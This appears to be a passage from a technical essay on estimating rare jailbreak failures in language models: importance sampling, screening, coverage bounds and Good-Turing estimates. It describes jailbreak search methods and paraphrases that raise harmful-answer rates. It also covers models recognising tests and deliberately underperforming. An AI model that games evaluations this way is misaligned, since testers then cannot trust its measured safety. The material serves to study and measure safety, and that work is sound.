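The second method accounts for the questions already graded and never repeats one. The *CELEUS* method adds a smaller model's predictions about the ungraded answers and focuses on questions where those predictions are likely to be wrong. It needs 54 to 62 percent fewer grades than the standard method.

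A conventional interval of the same width needs at most about 1,540 random questions if the tester fixes the number beforehand. Even the best method that allows stopping at any time therefore used more samples here than a fixed-size test would need. Such methods are worth using when a test may be decided early, such as when a model is far worse than the limit. The *CELEUS* method also needs the target's answers to the whole question pool before grading starts, so in the cost equation it reduces spending on the judge (j) but not on the target (t).

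Intervals without this protection can be misleading. In a simulation for the same paper, an earlier adaptive method called Cer-Eval produced 95 percent intervals that missed the true value 16.1 percent of the time. Cer-Eval used the same results to group the questions and to calculate the interval, but its theory covers only groups fixed in advance.

Choosing questions strategically doesn't always help. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) compared several rules for selecting them on simulated benchmarks. No rule was best in every case, and picking questions at random was often competitive.

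A tester can also stop when an estimate seems precise enough. Pilditch (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested such a rule in *Knowing When to Stop*. On pass-or-fail tasks with success rates of about 5, 50 and 83 percent, the rule cut 59 to 84 percent of roughly 2,000 planned trials and barely changed the scores.

This rule can go wrong when events are rare. On simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65 percent, it stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7 percent, about four times the true rate. With a safeguard that treats the interval as five times wider when the rate is low, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8 percent. The safeguard can't help with much rarer events, such as a jailbreak that works once in 10,000 tries, because the rule's statistical model can't assign any single item a rate below 0.25 percent.

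### What a cheap screen throws away

Screening applies early stopping to a whole pool of probes. FAR.AI's eight-sample screen made finding a universal jailbreak 5 to 11 times cheaper. It suited that search because an attack that works most of the time is easy to identify from a few samples.

A screen is much less suitable for measuring total risk. Suppose ten of 1,000 probes produce a failure 20 percent of the time and the other 990 do so 0.1 percent of the time. The tester draws ten samples from each probe and keeps every probe with at least one failure. On average, the tester keeps about nine of the 20 percent probes and ten of the 0.1 percent probes. The discarded probes would account for about 40 percent of failures if users sent every probe equally often.

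The loss is far greater if attackers can repeat their attempts. With 1,000 tries per probe, about 636 of the 1,000 probes would produce at least one failure, and the screen would have discarded about 620 of them. A screen with a 95 percent chance of keeping a probe that fails 0.1 percent of the time needs 2,995 samples per probe, as many as the full test it was meant to avoid.

A better remedy is to test some of the discarded probes too. In this example, the tester could choose a random tenth of them, about 98 probes, and draw 1,000 samples from each. At one cent a sample, this costs about $980, on top of $100 for the screen and $190 for drawing 1,000 samples from each survivor. Drawing that many from all 1,000 probes would cost $10,000.

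Each failure in the random tenth then counts ten times in the estimate of the total, because it also represents discarded probes that nobody retested. *CELEUS* applies the same principle by giving every ungraded question a minimum chance of selection and weighting the results to match. Leaving out the weights made its estimates wrong by 1 to 2 percentage points, an error at least ten times as large as a failure rate of 0.1 percent.

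## Importance sampling for rare failures

A tester can sample some outcomes more often than others, as long as they weight the results to correct for it. Counting each failure in the retested tenth ten times is a simple case of this rule. Importance sampling applies the rule to a model's responses. The tester draws responses from a proposal model, a substitute that fails more often than the target, and usually counts each failure as a small fraction of one.

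### Deriving the estimator

For a given probe, let P(x) be the probability that the target gives response x, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts x as a failure and 0 otherwise. The target's failure probability p is the sum of P(x) × h(x) over all possible responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = sum of Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x).

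The right-hand side is an average over responses from the proposal. The tester can therefore draw n responses from the proposal and calculate

estimate of p = (1/n) × sum of w(x) × h(x), where w(x) = P(x) / Q(x).

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so anyone who can see those probabilities in both models can easily compute the weight w(x). The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the target can.

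Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The earlier figure of about a million plain samples, for estimating a p of 0.0001 with a standard error of 10 percent of p, comes from the formula (1 − p) / (p × 0.1²). Suppose a proposal makes every failing response exactly 2,000 times as likely, so it fails 20 percent of the time and each failure has a weight of 0.0005. Putting 0.2 in place of p in the same formula gives 400 samples. About 80 of them would be failures, so the weighted estimate would be about 80 × 0.0005 / 400 = 0.0001, which matches p. At one cent a sample, the cost falls from about $10,000 to $4.

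### How unequal weights use up the gain

No real proposal distribution raises the probability of every failure by the same factor. Suppose that 79 of the 80 failures have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.0321. The estimate is still 0.0001, but a single response accounts for 80 percent of it. If the tester had not drawn that response, the estimate would have been about 0.00002.

The effective sample size measures this fragility:

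effective number of failures = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here it is 1.6 instead of 80. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If the proposal fails at a rate r, the squared relative error of the estimate is

[(1 − r) + D] / (r × n),

where D measures how unevenly the proposal raises different failures and is zero when all the weights are equal. In a large sample, the effective share of the failures is 1/(1 + D). The table keeps r at 20 percent.

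| Effective share of failures | Samples for a 10 percent error |
|---|---|
| All | 400 |
| 1 in 2 | 900 |
| 1 in 10 | 4,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 49,900 |

Long responses make the problem worse, because small differences at each token multiply. If P/Q averages 1.05 per token in one 100-token response and 0.95 in another, their weights differ by a factor of about 22,000.

### The sampler built by Angell and colleagues

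Angell and colleagues built their proposal distribution from the target model by adjusting its internal activations so that it refuses less. Too strong an adjustment produces failures that the target would hardly ever write, so the sampler has two ways to stay close to the target. It can mix the adjusted model's token probabilities with the target's, and it can switch to the target after a set number of tokens. After the switch, the sampling probabilities are the same as the target's, so the importance weight stops changing.

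Angell and colleagues used about a tenth of the 313 requests to choose the strength of the adjustment, the mixing share and the switching point. They drew responses under randomly chosen settings and looked for the setting that gave the failures the highest probability, after weighting. This search requires rescoring the responses under each setting, but not generating new responses. They then used the same setting for all requests to a given target model.

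With 1,000 weighted samples per request, most estimates came close to those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues estimate a 10- to 20-fold saving and report that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 0.0001. They also estimated how often two models flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

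The 10- to 20-fold saving and the much larger 2,500-fold ideal measure different things. At a failure probability of 0.0001, 10,000 plain samples contain one failure on average, so the reference estimate they give is very rough. The comparison shows how few weighted samples can match that rough estimate, but not how many a precise estimate would need.

### What the validation covered

The comparison left out every request that had no failures in 10,000 plain samples. For Olmo-3-7B, that removed about 257 of the 313 requests.

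The exclusion also distorts the comparison for the rarest failures that remain. A request with a true failure probability of 0.00001 has a 9.5 percent chance of producing at least one failure in 10,000 samples. If it does, the reference will be at least 0.0001, and a perfect weighted estimate will look at least ten times too low. Otherwise, the request is excluded. The excluded requests could have been a useful check, since 10,000 samples without a failure are strong evidence against any weighted estimate well above 0.0003.

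Some of the published estimates are far outside the tested range. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹², or one failure in 200 billion responses, which would cost $2 billion to generate by plain sampling. Yang and colleagues point out that the smallest reference value above zero was 0.0001, which is 20 million times the estimate. The estimate shows that Phi-4 would almost never write the particular failures sampled from the proposal, but it is much weaker evidence that Phi-4 would almost never fail in some other way.

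Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, compared this sampler with their own method, which has no proposal model. Their method starts many responses from the target and pauses them at checkpoints. It copies the partial responses that look likely to end in failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that their total stays the same. If 10 of 1,000 partial responses look likely to fail, the method might expand them to 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and cut the other 990 to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. If 50 of the 500 copies then end in failure and none of the other responses do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1 percent. The estimate is right on average even if the method copies the wrong responses, but poor choices make it noisier.

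The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run. The errors are for the average of five runs. The last column is the typical error for five runs of plain sampling, calculated from the standard formula.

| Type of request | Failure rate in 10,000 plain samples | Angell and colleagues' sampler | Liu and colleagues' method | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
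| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Neither method clearly beats plain sampling here, because these failures are common enough for plain sampling to find. On illegal goods, the older sampler found about four failures per run, with an effective number of one. The test may be unfair to this sampler, because its proposal is meant to fail more often than the target, but on disinformation it failed slightly less often, in 2.3 percent of responses. Another method in the comparison, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), learns to steer partial responses towards the wanted outcome, but found no failures on illegal goods in any of its five runs.

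Liu and colleagues also tested a rarer event, a toxic continuation that a small story-writing model produces about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version of their method was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. The sampler from Angell and colleagues was about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling, judging by how much the estimates varied over 40 runs. An efficiency gain on one model and set of requests may therefore not carry over to another.

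### Trained proposals and Markov chains

Yang and colleagues train a copy of the target model to produce the rare event and penalize it for differing too much from the original. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after counting the computation for training. With 128 samples on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, 95 percent of the estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

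Each of these events was the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the text. Yang and colleagues could therefore calculate accurate reference values from the model's token probabilities, so their validation goes much further than the one by Angell and colleagues. Training was also easier, because the method could directly raise the probability of that token. A tester looking for harmful answers would need a different training signal, because such answers can take many forms.

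Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a method from statistical physics. They cut a finished text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours extreme scores. The successive texts form a Markov chain, in which each text depends only on the one before. The researchers run several chains that favour extreme scores to different degrees, then combine and reweight the results. Neighbouring texts in a chain are often similar, so even a long chain can have a small effective sample size.

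Yang and colleagues experimented with a story-writing model with 8 million parameters, measuring how often its text was unusually hard to read or improbable. They didn't test safety failures. When they tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found none with a probability below about 0.00001. They attribute this to the method's small edits, which make it hard to get from one kind of text to a very different one.

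### Rare inputs

All these methods estimate how often random sampling from a fixed prompt leads to a failure. A tester can also make decoding deterministic, so that each prompt has one answer, and estimate the share of prompts that lead to a failure. If a model always fails on one prompt in a billion and never on the rest, its failure probability is 1 for that prompt and 10⁻⁹ over all prompts, and repeating any other prompt would never reveal the failure.

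Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced this version of the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of tokens to transformers with one, two and four layers and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

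Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate the probability that a model produces a chosen token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely and reweights them. They point out that any red-teaming search can become an estimator in this way if the tester can calculate the weights. Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability without finding a failing input. Its main version records the model's final internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. In principle, 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may produce the token.

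Importance sampling did better than the other approach, and both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find at least one failure, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen 256-bit hash, so a search would give an estimate of zero. Treating the hash as random gives a sensible estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶.

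Their scoring rule couldn't handle estimates of zero, so they first adjusted every method's results with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu scored the same methods without the adjustment, and the ranking changed. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation gave usable estimates that tended to be too high.

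Parulekar and Liu also introduced a multilevel method, which replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones:

p = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(reach the failure, given the last level).

Each level is a threshold for how close the chosen token is to being the top prediction. At each level, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random so they don't stay identical. Nine levels that each keep one in ten activations would reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 activations per level and fully independent copies, the relative error would be about 28 percent. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion inputs for the same precision. In practice, the multilevel method needs well over 9,000 evaluations, because separating the copies takes many extra steps.

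The best method depends on how bad underestimates are compared with overestimates. When the two counted about equally, the multilevel method had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted for much more, extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. The comparison is noisy for the rarest events, where even 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four successes.

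The multilevel method also depends on a fitted model of what activations look like, and some of the activations it explores may not correspond to any text. The tests used tiny models, random tokens and one-token outputs, so they don't show how well any of these methods would estimate the share of real prompts that jailbreak a large model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the same multilevel idea to models whose internals the tester can't see.

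### Costs that the sample count leaves out

The sampler from Angell and colleagues needs the target's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed commercial model. The method from Liu and colleagues can work without internal activations if a judge scores the partial responses, but the tester must be able to pause and resume each response. With ten checkpoints, judging could cost up to ten times as much per response.

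Each weighted sample costs more than a plain one because the tester has to calculate its probability under both models. Suppose the illustrative one cent per sample is split evenly between the response and the judge. If running both models doubles the cost of the response, a weighted sample costs 1.5 cents, so using a tenth as many samples cuts the bill by a factor of 6.7 instead of 10.

Building the proposal adds a fixed cost, assumed here to be $5,000 (an invented figure). Replacing 10,000 plain samples per request with 1,000 weighted ones saves $85 per request, so the tester breaks even after 59 requests. For 313 requests, the total falls from $31,300 to about $9,700, including the proposal. A tester with only ten requests would pay less with plain sampling. A new release of the target may require a new proposal.

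The judge's false alarms also become more damaging. In the ideal example, a real failure has a weight of 0.0005, but a refusal has an average weight of about 1.25, because the proposal refuses less often than the target. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 400 samples, the estimate rises from 0.0001 to about 0.003. A person should therefore check the flagged responses with the largest weights first. Only about 80 responses are flagged, so reading them all is practical.

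### Failures the proposal doesn't write

Suppose the target has two unrelated ways of failing, each with a probability of 0.00005. The proposal fails in the first way in 20 percent of responses and in the second way in one response in a million. A tester who draws 400 samples from the proposal will typically see about 80 failures, all with equal weights, and report a failure probability of 0.00005 with an error of about 10 percent, when the true probability is twice that.

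The estimator is still right on average, but only because about one run in 2,500 includes a failure of the neglected kind. That failure has a weight of 50 and raises the run's estimate to more than 12 percent. All the other runs give estimates that are too low, yet their effective sample sizes look excellent because the formula uses only the failures the tester has seen. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about their method.

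Liu and colleagues show how large the error can be. They built proposals for a strict definition of a toxic story, then reused the samples with a looser definition, which raised the true probability nearly sevenfold, from 0.0044 to 0.029 percent. With the reused samples from Angell and colleagues' method, the estimate rose less than threefold and was 58 percent too low. A tester without the reference figure would have seen no sign of the error in the result. Most versions of Liu and colleagues' own method, which draws only from the target, stayed within about 2 percent of the reference figure.

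For the same reason, the rule of three doesn't apply when samples drawn from a proposal contain no failures. If no importance weight can exceed M, the upper confidence bound on the target's failure probability is about 3 × M / n. Suppose the sampler draws each of ten tokens from an equal mixture of the target's probabilities and another distribution. M could then be as high as 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and 1,000 samples without a failure would give no useful bound, because the formula's result would be above 1.

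A tester can limit the danger by drawing some complete responses from the target and calculating every weight against the mixture of target and proposal. If a tenth of 10,000 samples come from the target, no weight can exceed 10, and finding no failures bounds the failure rate at 0.3 percent. The 1,000 target samples would give the same bound alone, so the other 9,000 help only with failures that the proposal can produce.

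## What coverage an affordable budget can guarantee

A test that finds no failures supports a claim only about what the tester sampled. If a model refuses one prompt a million times, the tester learns a lot about how it responds to that prompt but very little about how it responds to others. "Coverage" can mean at least five different things in red teaming, and each needs its own kind of sampling.

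| What the claim covers | What the tester has to sample | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | Many responses to it from the same version of the model | Any other wording |
| A distribution of requests | Requests drawn at random from that distribution | Requests that are more common in real use than in the test |
| A finite attack library | Every entry, or entries drawn at random | Attacks outside the library |
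| The attacks a given searcher would find | Separate campaigns, each started afresh | A different searcher, or a longer campaign |
| All possible attacks | No sampling scheme is enough | – |

Every claim also depends on a judge that catches the failures.

A library is finite, so a tester can cover all of it, but may not be able to afford to. The toolkit that Timm and colleagues used for FAR.AI's leaderboard allows more than 100 million combinations. At the illustrative price of one cent per sample, sampling one response to each combination would cost over $1 million for a single harmful request and would still miss most of the combinations that work only one time in ten.

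### Why no sample covers every attack

Two models might refuse every harmful request, except that one of them complies whenever the prompt contains a certain string of 20 random letters. An attacker who knows the string would succeed every time. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so a tester who tries a million of them has about a 5 in 10²³ chance of hitting the right one. Both models will almost certainly pass the test, so it provides practically no evidence about which is which.

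Real jailbreaks are seldom this well hidden, or red teams would hardly ever find one. But a guarantee against all attacks would have to cover this case too, and no affordable number of samples can rule it out. Ordinary software testing has the same problem. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that a tester who finds no flaw can't state with any degree of confidence that none exists, however long the test runs.

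### One $10,000 budget, spent four ways

A budget of $10,000 buys a million samples at one cent each, or 20 campaigns at $500 each. The table shows what the tester can claim if none of the samples is a failure, and what the tester can claim if none of the campaigns succeeds.

| Design | What the result limits | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One probe, 1,000,000 samples | That probe's failure probability | 3 in a million |
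| 1,000 probes, 1,000 samples each | Each probe's failure probability | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 random probes, one sample each | The average over the population of probes | 3 in a million |
| 20 independent campaigns | The chance that another such campaign succeeds | 14% |

If some of the 1,000 probes fail and the tester reports bounds only for the rest, the 0.3 percent bound may not hold for all the rest. If every probe had a true failure rate slightly above 0.3 percent, about 50 would still produce no failures by luck, and the tester would report too low a bound for each of them. To be 95 percent confident that all the bounds hold together, the tester can allow each one only a 0.005 percent chance of being wrong, which raises the bound to ln(20,000)/1,000, or about 1 percent. If none of the 1,000 probes fails, the 0.3 percent bound holds for all of them at once with 95 percent confidence, because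 any probe with a higher rate would have had at least a 95 percent chance of producing a failure.

The million-probe design assumes that new probes cost nothing. At $1 per probe, the budget covers only about 9,900, and the bound rises to 0.03 percent. The bound rises further if the probes come from a few templates, since related probes provide less information.

A bound of 3 in a million allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion comparable requests, meaning requests drawn from the same population as the test. For the single-probe design, these are repeats of the same prompt. Lowering the bound to 3 in a billion would take a billion samples with no failures, at a cost of $10 million.

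The campaigns give by far the weakest bound, since each counts as one trial however many probes it contains. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 299 unsuccessful campaigns, or about $150,000. But only the campaigns measure what happens when an attacker learns from the model's answers, so the other three designs could all produce no failures on a model that a competent attacker would break in an afternoon.

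### Estimating what a search has missed

A search that finds failures also gives some information about those it hasn't found. Suppose a tester sorts 200 successful attacks into families by technique. If 12 of them are each the only attack in their family, about 6 percent (12/200) of further successes should come from families the tester has never seen.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It works because any one of the 200 successes would have looked new only if none of the other 199 belonged to its family, which is true of 12 of the 200.

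The counts also give a rough number of missing families. Ecologists use a formula called Chao1, which for large samples is approximately

unseen families ≈ (families seen once)² / (2 × families seen twice).

With 12 families seen once and six seen twice, it suggests that 12 more remain unseen.

The estimate comes with a guarantee, but a loose one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a version for N independent observations. With 95 percent confidence, the error is at most

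1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N).

With 200 successes, the guaranteed margin of error is 36 percentage points, so the true share of unseen families could be from zero to 42 percent. Guaranteeing a margin of 5 points takes more than 10,000 successes. These margins cover the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the estimator to arbitrary facts in a model's training data, some of which appear only once. It seems largely untried on jailbreaks. One obstacle is that the estimate depends on how the tester defines a family. If every small variation counts as its own family, all 200 successes are unique and the estimate is 100 percent, but if the tester recognises only three broad families, the estimate is probably zero.

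Böhme brought these methods from ecology to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software and checks for crashes. Each input corresponds to a caught animal, and each path through the code to a species. In one example, a fuzzer ran 973 million inputs through an image-processing library in a week without a crash. It found 5,392 paths, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was 5,408. The estimated share of paths found reached 97.7 percent after one day and rose only to 99.7 percent over the next six, so a tester tracking it could have moved on to other software sooner.

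*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the method also works when the fuzzer has found no errors. Any input that triggers an error would count as a new species, so the chance of an error can't exceed the chance of finding a new species. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) uses the term "residual risk" for the chance that the next input reveals a bug.

A red-teamer could likewise sort harmless responses into kinds, such as flat refusals and safe partial answers. If five of 1,000 responses were each the only one of its kind, the estimated chance that the next response would be of a new kind, harmful or not, would be 0.5 percent. But if none of the 1,000 responses were harmful, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the chance of a harmful response, so the estimator is more useful once a search has found some failures.

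The Good-Turing estimate can be too low or too high. Lee and Böhme show that it can be much too high when one input reveals several new things at once. In their invented example, the hundredth test run enters an unexplored part of a program and reaches more than 1,000 new pieces of code. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Their correction counts the runs that contain something unique, three out of 100 in this case, instead of every unique piece of code. On eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. Jailbreaks raise the same problem, because one successful prompt may combine several techniques. The tester should count the successes that contain a technique seen only once, rather than the number of such techniques.

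When a search learns from earlier results, the standard estimators err in the opposite direction. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) examines fuzzers that choose new inputs based on what earlier ones revealed about the program. The chance of finding a particular bug then rises during the campaign, and the estimators substantially understate the remaining risk. A tester who trusts them may stop too early, when a campaign would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. Most serious red-teaming campaigns adapt in this way, so a low Good-Turing estimate from one of them isn't a safe upper limit on the remaining risk.

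In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But the number of additional bugs found in a fixed time grew only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of machines, so each new bug might require twice as many machines as the last. In their illustration, a company multiplies its machines by 100 and finds five new critical bugs. After the company fixes them, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer on 100 times as many machines as the company now uses would find at most about five more.

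If jailbreak families followed this pattern, with the budget doubling for each new family, a tester who had spent $10,000 would need a budget of about $10 million to find ten more. An attacker using the same search with ten times the tester's budget would find only about three families that the tester had missed.

### When the searcher changes

All these estimates describe one searcher. According to Böhme, they apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and only if its chance of hitting each species stays roughly constant. He compares the fuzzer's limits to those of a net, which can't catch animals smaller than its mesh. The number of fish in the net doesn't show how many smaller ones swam through.

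The same holds for a new kind of attacker. If a search uses only English text, its results can't be used to estimate how many attacks would work through images, and its Good-Turing estimate may be close to zero only because it has exhausted the English attacks. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models this for software flaws. In its scenarios, simple fuzzers that make random changes to inputs stop finding flaws after a few months, while three other kinds of searcher are still finding them ten years later. These results come from a mathematical model with chosen parameters, but they show why a search that has stopped finding flaws is weak evidence that none remain.

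Timm and colleagues describe FAR.AI's figure of "over $14,200" as the least an attacker will have to spend, with 95 percent confidence, to find a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. That holds only for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools to draw attacks at random from its pool, which has no adaptive attacks. The figure also doesn't cover attacks on agents, because every test was a chat.

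Even for random search, the figure is closer to a minimum *average* cost than to a minimum cost. If the share of working variants were exactly at the statistical limit, an attacker who spent a tenth of that average would still succeed about 10 percent of the time.

The figure also gives little information about any particular model, because it is the same in every case without a jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. It is better read as a sign that the search found no jailbreak than as a price.

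None of the 500 variants that FAR.AI's expert wrote worked on the two robust models either, which adds some evidence. But they all came from one person, and one expert's failure gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the share of similar experts who would succeed.

### From the test to real use

A bound on a distribution of requests is useful to a developer only if the test requests resemble what users send. Kaur compared two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a standard measure of shared vocabulary, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A comparison based on meaning gave almost the same result. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they differed from real use, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is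 representative.

Kaur points out that this criticism is weaker than it may seem. Most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it, so a benchmark of harmful requests ought to look different from ordinary conversation. For misuse, it matters whether the benchmark resembles the requests of real attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of those requests, and thinks building one is more urgent than making the existing benchmarks bigger.

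A small mismatch between test requests and real ones can invalidate a guarantee. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 10 million test requests but one in 1,000 real ones. A test with a million probes has a 90 percent chance of missing it and giving a bound of 3,000 failures per billion requests, when the model would fail a million times per billion in real use. To apply the bound to real use, the tester has to assume a limit on how much more common any kind of request can be there than in the test. If that limit is a factor of 100, the bound also rises by a factor of 100.

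Searching for failures doesn't solve this problem. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

The paraphrase experiment by Angell and colleagues shows that we can infer little about rewordings of a probe from a bound on the original. Grok-3 rephrased each of 309 requests 25 times and refused to rewrite four others, which were related to biosecurity. The table gives the importance-sampling estimates for one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

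| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The very small estimates are the least reliable, for the reasons given in the previous section. The large estimates are easy to check, and plain sampling of the worst rewrites agreed with them.

If the estimate for Phi-4 is right, a tester who spent all $10,000 on the original wording would have a 39 percent chance of seeing no failures and reporting an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate. But a user who chose the worst rewrite would get a harmful answer about one time in five.

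The same money would pay for about 124 samples of each of the 26 wordings of all 309 requests. A tester would then have a 95 percent chance of catching any particular wording that fails at least 2.4 percent of the time, which includes all three rewrites in the table. This is a far better use of the budget for a tester worried about ordinary users, though it covers only the wordings that Grok-3 tends to write.

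A bound also stops being valid when the developer changes the model or its filters. Timm and colleagues tested two successive versions of Grok, 4.3 and 4.5, with the same variants. The expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more of them overall. An improvement in one domain is therefore no evidence that the old bounds still hold in another.

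**A model that recognises the test.** Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. The effect on a bound is easy to calculate in a simple case. Say the model recognises a test in a share d of samples, independently each time, and never fails when it does. Then n clean samples limit its failure rate in real use to about

3 / [n × (1 − d)].

With a million samples, the bound is 3 in a million if the model never recognises the test, 30 in a million if it does so 90 percent of the time, and 3,000 in a million if it does so 99.9 percent of the time. If it always recognises the test, there is no bound. The tester rarely knows how often the model recognises the test, and the model may be most likely to recognise it on the requests where it would otherwise fail.

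A model's ability to recognise tests matters less for jailbreaks than for misbehaviour that needs no attacker. A real attacker's prompts look much like a red-teamer's, so a model that refuses whenever it suspects a test will often refuse the attacker too. An agent that behaves well in a simulated office but badly in a real one is a harder problem, because its ordinary work may look nothing like the test. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations and tasks.

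### Whether cleverer sampling escapes the limit

Plain sampling needs about 1/p samples to find a failure that occurs with probability p. Importance sampling can need far fewer for a single probe, but it doesn't remove the limit for a distribution of requests.

At the earlier illustrative costs of $5,000 to build the proposal and 1.5 cents per weighted sample, the $10,000 budget pays for 1,000 weighted samples on each of 333 requests. If the proposal is good, the tester can estimate failure probabilities of 0.0001 or lower, while 1,000 plain samples would usually miss failures that rare. But even if every estimate is below 0.0001, up to 0.9 percent of the requests in the population could have a higher failure probability, because the tester has looked at only 333 of them. Lowering that figure to 3 in a million would take a million requests, however well the tester measured each one.

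The gain for a single probe is also an estimate, not a guarantee, because the proposal may never generate some of the target's failures. Importance sampling can make each entry in an attack library cheaper to measure, but the tester still has to go through the entries. It also doesn't measure what another searcher would find.

An adaptive search can also need fewer than 1/p attempts if near misses show how to improve the next guess. Blind guessing has almost no chance of finding the secret 20-letter string in the earlier example. But if the model's answers revealed whether each letter was right, an attacker could find the string in at most 520 guesses, 26 for each position. Real attackers use weaker hints, such as a refusal that becomes less firm.

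However, adaptive search helps more with finding failures than with ruling them out. If it finds none, there may have been none to find, or the model's outputs may have contained no hints of them. The tester can't tell which without knowing how the model's failures are arranged. Kaur calls the performance of adaptive methods on rare failures the most important open question for her limits. If someone showed that these methods reliably need fewer than about 1/p trials, testers could afford to rule out a wider range of failure rates.
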